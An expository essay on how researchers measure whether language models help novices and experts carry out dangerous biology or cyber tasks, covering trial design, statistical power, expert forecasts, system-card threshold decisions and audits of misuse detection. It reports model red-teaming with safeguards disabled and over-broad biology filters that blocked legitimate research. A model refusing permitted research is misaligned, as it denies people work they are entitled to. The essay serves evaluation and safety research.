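Researchers start by recruiting people whose skills match those of the misusers they worry about, since they can't recruit people who intend harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, which accepted only adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

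Next, the researchers randomly choose which participants get AI in addition to the resources everyone has. If participants could choose, the more skilled ones might pick AI, and their better results could be mistaken for an effect of AI. In the laboratory trial, both groups had search engines, videos and online textbooks, and one group also had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Filters blocked AI tools for the control group. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in, so the training could not favour one group.

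The task has to be harmless but require the same skills as the misuse. Hong and colleagues used five separate laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and used only non-pathogenic materials. The instructions gave objectives but no methods.

Before the trial started, the researchers registered completion of three core tasks as the main outcome, so that they couldn't choose the most striking result afterwards. The trial also had four secondary outcomes. If AI had no effect on any of them, four independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false positive 19% of the time.

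Scorers should not know which participants had AI. In one study, two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them. Participants inevitably know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they try.

Finally, the analysis should include everyone in their original group, even those who quit. Twenty-five of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted them as failures. This affected one result, on the cell-culture task, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among only those who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). The second comparison is less trustworthy because AI might have influenced who stayed, although the groups lost similar numbers of people (13 and 12).

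### Novices, experts and the yardstick

A trial with novices tests whether AI can replace training, while a trial with experts tests whether it removes obstacles that trained people still face, such as needing a technique outside their specialty. Results from one group don't apply to the other, because experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and novices may be unable to do either.

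Experts are also harder to divide into comparable groups, because a recent graduate and a laboratory head may have little in common. A crossover design avoids this by comparing each person with themselves. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a pilot study on repairing vulnerable software, has each participant work on two programs alone and two with a language model, with web access throughout. If a person's scores on two tasks correlate at 0.6, a crossover with 20 experts is about as precise as a trial with 100 experts split into two groups. However, people who use the AI first can apply what it taught them to later tasks without it, which would make the AI look less useful than it is.

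Novices' scores mean little unless they are compared with those of experts working without AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices a difficult written virology test. Novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with AI, which is a low score but higher than the 22.2% that experts scored without AI. On a molecular biology test, experts without AI outscored novices with AI, 32.5% to 25.3%.

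The novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts only 15 to 30, so the comparison favours the novices. A test of whether AI closes the gap with experts would need to give both groups the same time limit. Matching experts on a written test also doesn't show that a novice could do an expert's work in a laboratory.

### Two trials with opposite headlines

The laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI, while Zhang and colleagues reported that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks.

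| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, 77 with AI and 76 without | 57 novices, 10 for written questions and 47 for coding tasks |
| Assignment | Random, one condition per person | The 10 alternated between conditions, and the 47 had one condition each |
| Work | 39 four-hour laboratory sessions | Up to 13 hours on a task |
| Result without AI | 6.6% finished the core sequence | About 5% accuracy |
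| Result with AI | 5.2% finished | Over 17% accuracy |
| Effect (95% interval) | Risk ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

The last row compares two measures. A risk ratio divides one success rate by the other, while an odds ratio divides the odds (successes per failure). An accuracy of 5% is odds of 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy therefore rose to about 3.5 times its starting level, a little less than the headline figure. The two measures differ more when success is common. In the laboratory trial's cell-culture task, the risk ratio was 1.25 but the odds ratio was 1.79.

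Only nine people completed the laboratory trial's core sequence, four with AI and five without, so Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses much more of the data than the registered outcome does, but it is weaker evidence because they chose it after the trial.

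Participants with AI also tended to get further. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Under the statistical model for this outcome, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

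Zhang and colleagues' estimate is based on roughly 200 written questions, but only ten people, most of them hourly staff, answered them. If those ten were unusually good at using AI, adding more questions would not reveal it. There is some reason to suspect they were, because some participants had experience testing language models.

### Explaining the difference

Both trials used 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so model age cannot explain their different results. The laboratory group also gained access to the newer GPT-5 in the later weeks. Model age does matter when applying either result to the models of late 2026.

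Safeguards can't explain the difference either. Hong and colleagues' models had their safety classifiers switched off, which should have made them more helpful. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. However, this figure comes from automated coding of written comments, and the same coding found refusals by a language model in the comments of 22% of the control group, who had no language model. The published percentages also correspond to fractions of 77, although only 57 people took part, so some participants were apparently counted more than once.

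The type of work is a better explanation. A participant in a written test can copy the model's answer and get the model's score, but a participant in a laboratory still has to carry out the instructions. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows physical technique better than text does.

This lack of tacit skill, the practical knowledge people usually pick up by doing or watching, explains only part of the result. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on tacit skill, but more than half of the control group succeeded, and AI seemed to help. On the molecular-cloning task, the models often gave incorrect technical information, a failure of knowledge that a written test could have detected.

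Participants may also have failed to get the best out of the models, a problem researchers call elicitation. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Heavy users did not do significantly better on cell culture, but the interval for the usage odds ratio ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so a large benefit is still possible. Struggling participants may also have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit of heavy use.

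Zhang and colleagues' results show more directly that elicitation matters. On the molecular-biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with AI. Models also beat assisted novices on LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, by 60.5% to 42.2%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general test on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. A few participants had found its questions online, which may have inflated the novices' score.

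Poor elicitation limited people in both trials, so it can't fully explain the different results. A trial could measure the effect of poor elicitation by adding a third group with the same models and several days of practice on similar tasks. If that group did much better than the ordinary AI group, the original trial would have underestimated what a patient misuser could achieve.

### What 76 people per arm can detect

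Part of the contrast may be due to chance, because the laboratory trial was too small to reliably detect a difference at the success rates observed. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core sequence. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people per arm has a statistical power of 90%, meaning a 90% chance of a significant result.

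Five of the 76 people in the control group succeeded, so the AI group would have needed 13 successes among 77 (17%) for a significant result on the one-sided exact test that Hong and colleagues used. Even if AI raised the true success rate to 17%, the group would often have fewer than 13 successes by chance. The next table gives the approximate power if the true control rate is 6.6%.

| True success rate with AI | Chance of a significant result |
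|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 13% (twice the control rate) | 29% |
| 17% | 56% |
| 22% | Just over 80% |
| 27% | 95% |

The trial had 80% power only if AI more than tripled the success rate, to about 22%. Hong and colleagues' own calculation gives higher power, at 36% for a doubling of the odds (a rise to about 12%) and 73% for a tripling (to about 17%). By either calculation, the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take about 280 people per arm.

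The trial did provide evidence against very large effects. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a 2.25-fold increase. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, a result as low as 4 out of 77 would have been extremely unlikely. The trial was also a rare chance to check expert judgement about AI misuse against an experiment, and the experts overestimated both success rates.

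A developer who wants to claim that a model gives no important help should name the largest acceptable uplift beforehand and test whether the data exclude it. A non-significant result is not enough, because a small study can easily produce one. If AI has no effect and 6.6% of each group succeeds, a trial with 76 people per arm has about an 80% chance of excluding a ten-percentage-point uplift. Excluding a five-point uplift with the same reliability would take about 300 people per arm.

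### Smaller trials before and since

Earlier trials found little uplift, but most could have detected only large effects. In 2024, OpenAI tested 100 experts and students on planning tasks related to biological threats. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), access to GPT-4 produced at most a mild, non-significant improvement in accuracy over the internet alone. If OpenAI split the participants equally into four groups (experts and students, each with and without AI), each group had 25 people. A comparison of two groups that size has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect.

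A red-team study published in the same year by RAND, a research organisation, found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans made with and without AI (p = 0.64). The study had only 15 teams, and so only 15 observations. Even if the teams were split as equally as possible between the two conditions, the study would have 80% power only for a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. It could therefore have missed effects that a security agency would consider serious.

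*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists other trials up to 2026. Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a 2024 trial with 30 experts, and no evidence of uplift in a 2025 laboratory trial with eight participants. In a 2025 laboratory pilot with five people per arm, the AI group tended to do better, but the sample was too small to support a conclusion. Hong and colleagues also include work reported by the UK's AI Security Institute among the earlier laboratory studies that were very small or short.

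The largest effects from a developer's own trials are in Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for its Claude 4 models, with uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Without a margin of error, these figures can't establish how much more helpful Opus was. But they fit better with Zhang and colleagues' results than with the null findings of 2024, as one would expect if newer models help more with planning.

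In November 2026, the AI company Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes a trial comparing its new model, Beam, with an existing model, Kimi K3. Ten novices used each model to write a plan for a task related to biological weapons, and the researchers scored the plans against 14 criteria. The difference in scores between the two models was not statistically significant. The researchers did not test whether the plans would work. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

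Comparing Beam with Kimi K3, rather than with the internet, tests whether releasing Beam would help misusers more than a model they can already use. Equal results could mean that both models help a great deal or that neither helps at all. This approach can also hide gradual change. If each of five successive models adds two percentage points over the last one, a small trial would miss each increase, but the fifth model would be ten points above the original baseline.

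### Problems reported by people who run the trials

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. The interviews covered 16 studies, six mainly about biology and others on topics such as cybersecurity and software engineering. The median study had 110 participants. Three of the studies will probably stay unpublished because of security or commercial concerns. The interviewees described ten kinds of problem and suggested remedies.

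| Problem | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The trial doesn't answer the decision-maker's question | It tests today's users, but the decision depends on users in a few years | Record beforehand what each result would imply |
| The task covers only one route to harm | No uplift on one route leaves the others untested | Shared libraries of tasks, with scores for each step |
| The control condition is unclear | Everyday software already contains AI | Standard controls that specify which technology AI replaces |
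| Participants differ from the people of interest | Students take the place of attackers | Natural experiments, such as staggered product launches |
| Skill with AI varies and changes | Someone who has never used a chatbot may get little from it | Measure this skill, offer training and balance the groups |
| The model changes during the trial | It starts refusing requests that it used to answer | Fixed model versions for the whole study |
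| The control group gets help from AI | People cheat or share tips | Separate the groups, block AI sites and let people admit violations without penalty |
| Expectations affect performance | People with AI may feel more confident and try harder | Keep scorers and analysts unaware of the groups, which solves only part of the problem |
| Reports omit the method | Readers can't tell whether participants had a day or a week | Secure publication rights by contract |
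| Results go out of date | Six months later, people know AI better | Explicit baselines and access to old model versions |

Some of these remedies work better for ordinary uses of AI than for misuse. A staggered launch could show how a chatbot affects office work, because many people do office work. Suppose a company gives a million people a new model one month early, and ten people per million attempt an attack each year. The early group would make fewer than one attempt on average in that month, so the company would learn almost nothing about misuse.

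One interviewee also suggested testing the study design on AI agents before recruiting people. This could be a cheap way to find confusing instructions, but simulated users behave too differently from people to be used to estimate uplift.

These trials can't be made fully realistic. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity trial worried that its artificial environment might not resemble real networks closely enough for the measured uplift to matter. In the laboratory trial, participants could read online forums but couldn't post questions or send messages. A real misuser could ask people for help, so the trial measured what AI adds for somebody working alone.

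### Who refuses to work without AI

A trial also needs people willing to work without AI, and they are becoming harder to find. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when studying software developers. Its first trial, from early 2025, had found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower. In August 2025 it began another with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

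The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less, but the uncertainty interval for each estimate included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection bias worse.

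Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 60 tasks and 50% on 40 others of the same length, for an average saving of 26%. If developers hold back 20 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving falls to 20%. If they hold back all 40, it falls to 10%. Random assignment can't correct this because it happens only after developers have chosen their tasks.

METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to one condition throughout. The last option would reduce how much developers pick and choose tasks, but it would also reduce the study's statistical power and make developers even more reluctant to join, since half of them would have no AI at all. METR also plans to use surveys and records of ordinary AI use.

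Misuse trials usually have fixed tasks, so they avoid much of the selection among tasks, but not the selection among people. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused random assignment, as any randomised trial must. If the people most skilled with AI are also the least willing to go eight weeks without it, the trial will underestimate what skilled users can do. Researchers can check for this by asking everyone who declines about their experience with AI and comparing their answers with those of the participants.

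### Guidelines for future trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides 33 guidelines that address many of these problems. Researchers should register their main outcome and analysis in advance, fix the model version, monitor who actually uses AI, and give both groups the same interface except for the AI. They should also test whether different scorers give the same work similar marks, and publish their data and code. The guidelines are sensible, but Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

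Kelly and colleagues recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims that AI has an effect. This is meant to reduce false positives, but it could cause problems in misuse research. Hong and colleagues would have needed about 147 people per arm rather than 75 if they had planned for this threshold with a two-sided test. Applying it without recruiting more people would have made them even more likely to miss real uplift. A false positive may be the worse mistake when the claim is that AI improves productivity, but missing a dangerous effect may be worse when a company is deciding whether a model is safe to release.

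The guidelines partly address this by recommending effect sizes and confidence intervals as well as p-values. When researchers expect little or no effect, the guidelines also suggest equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore. An equivalence test should be the main analysis in a misuse trial if the developer intends to use the result as evidence of safety.

### Whether benchmark scores predict uplift

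Human trials are slow and expensive, so developers would like to estimate uplift from benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that a model completes by itself. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on biology benchmarks. In an earlier study, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the virology test that Zhang and colleagues used. Models with such scores did not significantly help people complete the laboratory work.

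Benchmarks better predicted uplift on computer-based tasks, where AI improved novices' scores on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology exercise, in which people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. Everyone had received a key scientific paper, which may have reduced how much the AI could help. This suggests that uplift depends on what other resources the user has, and a benchmark that tests the model alone cannot measure this.

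Results from another benchmark are harder to reconcile with the human scores. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer-based biology tasks, and every agent beat the median human expert on all three. When Zhang and colleagues gave novices tasks from the same benchmark, AI raised the average score on one task from 16.7% to 77.8%, but novices found another task impossible with or without AI. The agents' success on that task did not carry over to novices using AI, though the agents may have been newer or better equipped than the novices' chatbots, and beating the median expert may not require a high score.

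Benchmarks may become more informative as machines take over more of the physical work. In three experiments, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a laboratory robot, and the robot assembled the intended DNA. When equipment can carry out a model's instructions directly, the user's manual skill matters less, so the model's benchmark score may better predict what the user can achieve.

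To find out how well benchmarks predict uplift, researchers would have to measure both for several models. They could randomly assign novices to one of five models, or to no AI, and compare the order of the models' uplift with the order of their benchmark scores. If the benchmark had no predictive value, the two orders would match exactly in only about one in 120 trials. The trial could rank the models only if they differed enough in uplift. At a control rate of 6.6%, distinguishing a model that doubles success from one that triples it would take roughly 400 people per model, so a computer-based task with higher success rates would be more practical to start with.

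## From measured help to predicted misuse

Predicting harm from the uplift measured in a trial also requires estimating how likely someone is to decide to attack, obtain what the attack requires, complete every step and escape detection. Trials measure only part of this, so forecasters and AI developers estimate the rest largely by judgement. The records they could use to correct those estimates cover only the misuse that somebody noticed.

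### The chain from help to harm

If an attack has five independent steps and an attacker has a 40% chance of completing each one, the chance of completing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Raising one step to 80% doubles that to 2%. Raising all five to 80% multiplies it by 32, to 33%. Small gains at every step can also matter more than a large gain at one, since raising all five from 40% to 50% triples the overall chance.

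If the steps are not independent, the results can be very different. Suppose the same skilled 40% of people pass every step and everyone else fails every step. Then 40% complete the attack, and raising the pass rate on one step to 80% doesn't change that, because everyone else still fails the other four. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers need the same participants to attempt the whole sequence, as Hong and colleagues' novices did with three core laboratory tasks. Retrying also raises the chance of success. Someone who can try each step three times, with a fresh 40% chance each time, has a 78% chance of passing each step and a 30% chance of completing all five, without any AI.

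The expected number of successful attacks a year also depends on how many people try. Suppose 10 people a year try, 20% of them obtain what they need, 5% of those complete the technical steps, and half of those escape detection. That gives 0.05 attacks a year, or one every 20 years. If AI raises the completion rate to 10%, the number doubles. If another 10 people also try because AI makes the project look feasible, it doubles again. No trial with recruited participants would detect the second doubling.

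| Term in the chain | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| How many people try | Judgement, with reports of blocked misuse as a minimum |
| Whether they obtain materials and equipment | Judgement, since laboratory trials usually supply these |
| Whether they complete the technical steps | Uplift trials, using harmless equivalents |
| Whether they escape detection | Judgement, sometimes informed by role-play |
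| How much harm a completed attack does | Judgement and historical cases |

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) treats access to biological knowledge as only one part of what a biological attack requires. An AI system that supplies all the necessary knowledge may add little risk if most would-be attackers would still fail for lack of equipment.

### Asking forecasters for the final probability

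Forecasters can estimate the probability of harm directly, without a number for each term. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants also gave forecasts that assumed AI had reached certain abilities.

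| Assumption | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The second and third forecasts are hard to reconcile. The world should be more dangerous if half of non-experts can make a virus than if AI does well on a written test, but the median forecast for the virus scenario was slightly lower. The gap may be noise, or the experts may have taken the test score as a sign of wider abilities. Either way, the figures are too rough to support fine comparisons between scenarios.

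Most participants expected AI to match the virologists' test scores only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices.

A later survey casts doubt on the conditional forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, after o3 had already met the condition under which earlier experts had forecast a 1.5% risk. The median forecast was 0.3%, the same as those experts' unconditional forecast. The two groups differed, so this doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. But a developer whose model passes the test can't conclude from the earlier forecast alone that the risk is now 1.5%.

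Parry and colleagues also compared forecasts of the laboratory trial, in which 6.6% of novices finished the core tasks without AI and 5.2% with it.

| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |

Biosecurity experts came between the two. The samples were small and the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but virologists' technical knowledge evidently did not make them good at predicting how beginners would do. The 15 most accurate respondents put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full group. Giving these respondents more weight, as Cooke's method would, is reasonable for questions about laboratory skill but less clearly justified for predicting how many people want to cause an epidemic.

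When 65 of the respondents learned the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it. This fivefold uplift raised the median only to 0.7%.

One explanation is that novices account for only part of the risk. The survey counted accidental leaks as human-caused outbreaks, and teaching novices would not make all such leaks more likely. If novices were responsible for 0.1 of the 0.3 percentage points, multiplying their share by five would raise the total to 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7%. Respondents may have reasoned differently, but the example shows why it is a mistake to multiply the total risk by the uplift measured in a trial.

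### Turning benchmark scores into risk

Risk modellers estimate each term separately so that others can see which assumption affects the result most. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) links each parameter, such as an attacker's chance of completing a step, to an AI benchmark task. Experts give a best guess and a range for the parameter at five levels of AI capability. They first work alone, then discuss their answers and estimate again. If they estimate the attacker's chance at 30% for the weakest level and 60% for the strongest, a developer can use a new model's benchmark score to choose a value.

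*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) applies this approach to one step of a cyberattack, using scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Although the scores are measured, converting them to probabilities still relies on expert opinion. The paper describes its results as a preliminary demonstration that could provide indicative probabilities for later models.

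Uncertainty grows as the terms multiply. Suppose experts believe each of five steps has a success rate between 20% and 60%. If their errors are independent, high and low estimates partly cancel, and the top of the plausible range for the whole chain is about 12 times the bottom. If they err in the same direction on every step, the range runs from 0.03% to 7.8%, a factor of 243. Independent errors are unlikely when the same people estimate every step. The estimates also take a lot of work, since a model with 30 parameters, five capability levels and two rounds requires 300 from each expert.

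*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates how many deaths AI assistance could cause, using historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. It assumes that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps with operational planning. On the publisher's summary page, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. In the PDF of the report, it rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The PDF's figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimated death toll depends heavily on the assumed severity of an epidemic as well as on how much AI helps attackers.

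Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates, though all with high uncertainty. Their agreement is convergent validity at best. Real outcomes could hardly test the estimates, because 50 years without such an epidemic would only show, by the rule of three, that the annual risk was below about 6%. Ruling out an annual risk of 1% would take 300 years without one, and the technology would change in that time.

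### How a system card reaches a threshold decision

A developer has to decide whether to release a model long before anyone could check a forecast of its misuse. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop novel ones. Neither threshold includes an estimate of how many people would try to make or use such weapons.

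In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed CB-1, although Anthropic was not fully confident that the model had. It concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. In September, Anthropic made the same two decisions for Mythos 5.1.

| Evidence | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
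|---|---|---|
| Written virology test, on which experts average 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.58, on an updated version |
| Planning exercise on a crop disease | Two of three teams of generalists beat all three teams with specialists | Specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the groups apart |
| Experts' ratings | Two biology experts rated it equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist | Biology experts gave a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift |
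| Main weaknesses | Few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement | The same, plus misread literature and poorly calibrated technical advice |

Anthropic considered the planning exercise the strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might cross CB-2. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic took the generalists' success as a sign that the model had cancelled the specialists' advantage.

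However, every team had the model, so the exercise could not show how large that advantage was without it. There were also too few teams. With three in each group, chance alone would put all the specialists ahead of all the generalists one time in 20, so even that result would have been weak evidence. Adding teams of both kinds without the model would test the claim directly.

The evidence against CB-2 also rests mostly on judgement. Reviewers of Mythos 5 found that it rarely produced novel approaches and went ahead with plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic could not test whether the biological designs would work, so it used graders' opinions in place of real outcomes. It regards its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for the decision. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic adds that red-teamers used a version without safeguards, in which the weaknesses may be more pronounced. If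 so, the red-teamers may have underrated the released model.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2. It objects that the decision may rest on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic reported no independent check of its chemical and biological findings. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemistry. One gave it a 0, and the other two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. No expert has given a model the top rating, "comparable to world-leading expert". But even if none of ten experts gave a model that rating, as many as 26% of all such experts might.

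Anthropic also hasn't published a rule for what result would have changed its decision. When it again decided that a model, this time Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. Without an answer, each model can be slightly better than the last and never be judged to cross the threshold. Anthropic could reduce this problem by stating, before testing, how many experts would have to give the top rating, or how well generalists would have to do compared with specialists working without AI.

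A fixed rule would also make changes to the threshold easier to judge. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification. The difference could matter because a model can meet a threshold for assisting experts more easily than one for replacing them. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success, although it does not replace world-leading specialists.

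Anthropic did not base its safeguards entirely on the classification. It released the public version of Mythos 5, called Claude Fable 5, with filters that restrict advanced biological research, and applied the same expanded safeguards to Claude Opus 5.5. This is a sensible response to a borderline result, but it affects legitimate researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. If all the removed blocks had stopped harmless requests, at most about 15% of the original blocks were correct.

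### Misuse reports as partial ground truth

Developers' reports of real misuse can help estimate how many people try to misuse AI, which trials don't measure. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development". This is evidence that people with relevant skills use AI in worrying ways, but "could support" describes a possible use of the work and does not establish that the scientists wanted a weapon.

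Such reports give only a minimum count. If a company confirms five serious attempts in a year, the true number could be five, six or 600. Trends are equally hard to interpret. A company that bans 100 accounts one year and 300 the next may have three times as much misuse, a better detector, or a stricter policy. To separate these explanations, it could apply the old detector and policy to a sample of the new year's accounts.

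Public incident records are also skewed, because journalists and courts tend to document misuse that ended in visible harm. An attempt that a safeguard stopped may appear only in the company's own files. A predictor trained on public incidents would therefore learn mostly about misuse that safeguards failed to prevent.

### What an audit of unflagged accounts reveals

The underlying problem is selective labels, since companies investigate mainly the accounts they have flagged. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 accounts. Its predictor flags 2,000, and reviewers confirm that 200 of those belong to misusers, so its precision is 10%. Its sensitivity appears to be 100%, as with the employer who investigated only flagged staff, because nobody has checked the other 998,000 accounts.

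The company then reviews 10,000 random unflagged accounts and finds one misuser. At that rate, the 998,000 unflagged accounts include about 100 missed misusers, so the estimated sensitivity is 200 out of 300, or 67%. This estimate is very imprecise because it rests on one finding. The exact 95% interval is about 2.5 to 556 missed misusers, or a sensitivity of 26% to 99%.

| Accounts audited | Misusers found | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval |
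|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 67% | 26% to 99% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 67% | 52% to 81% |

Auditing accounts that scored just below the threshold would find more misusers for the same effort. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed misusers are among the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged accounts. Reviewing 5,000 of those would uncover eight on average, which helps the company decide whether to lower its threshold. But it would not show how many misusers have low scores. If the company reviewed another 5,000 accounts from the remaining 948,000 and found no misusers, there could still be up to about 570 in that group. An audit meant to estimate sensitivity therefore has to include many low-scoring accounts.

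Reviewers' mistakes matter more among unflagged accounts than among flagged ones. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless account in 10,000 as misuse, an audit of 10,000 unflagged accounts would produce one false finding on average, even if the predictor had missed nobody. A second group of reviewers should therefore recheck every account labeled as misuse, mixed in with ordinary accounts so that they don't know which ones the first group labeled. Confirmed misuse still means only that someone broke the company's rules, which is a proxy for whether they would go on to cause harm.

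### Tumbler Ridge

The real outcome is usually missing, but it is known in one Canadian case. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company considered telling the police but decided that the activity did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

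About a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed the case, and some had urged managers to contact the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Townhall's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Mass Shooter for Violent Content* (2026). The shooter also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police released the shooter's name (Lee, *OpenAI updates alarm systems after murder suspect’s ChatGPT use*, 2026).

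OpenAI's rule for banning accounts flagged someone who later killed people, so it can detect at least some real cases, but its rule for telling the police missed the same person. The person's second account shows that a ban can fail to keep someone off the service, and that a count of accounts may not match the number of people using them.

One case cannot establish how accurate either rule is. People are discussing this flag because of what happened afterwards, and they don't hear about the flagged users who never hurt anyone. Suppose OpenAI banned 1,000 accounts in a year for similar content and one user later carried out an attack. Reporting all 1,000 would have meant reporting 999 people who did not. If OpenAI had banned only ten, the case for reporting them would be far stronger. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Knew of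 Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The number of comparable accounts is one of the most useful facts the lawsuit could reveal.

The case also doesn't show that a report would have prevented the attack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*, police knew about the shooter's mental health problems and had already removed guns from the home, though the guns were later returned. A report from OpenAI might have led police to act differently, but nobody can observe that outcome.

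Researchers who add such cases to an incident record also need to check the dates. CityNews mentions that the shooter's Roblox account was banned too, but Roblox told Reuters that it removed the account the day after the attack. Counting that ban as a prediction would credit the company with foresight for acting on information from the news.

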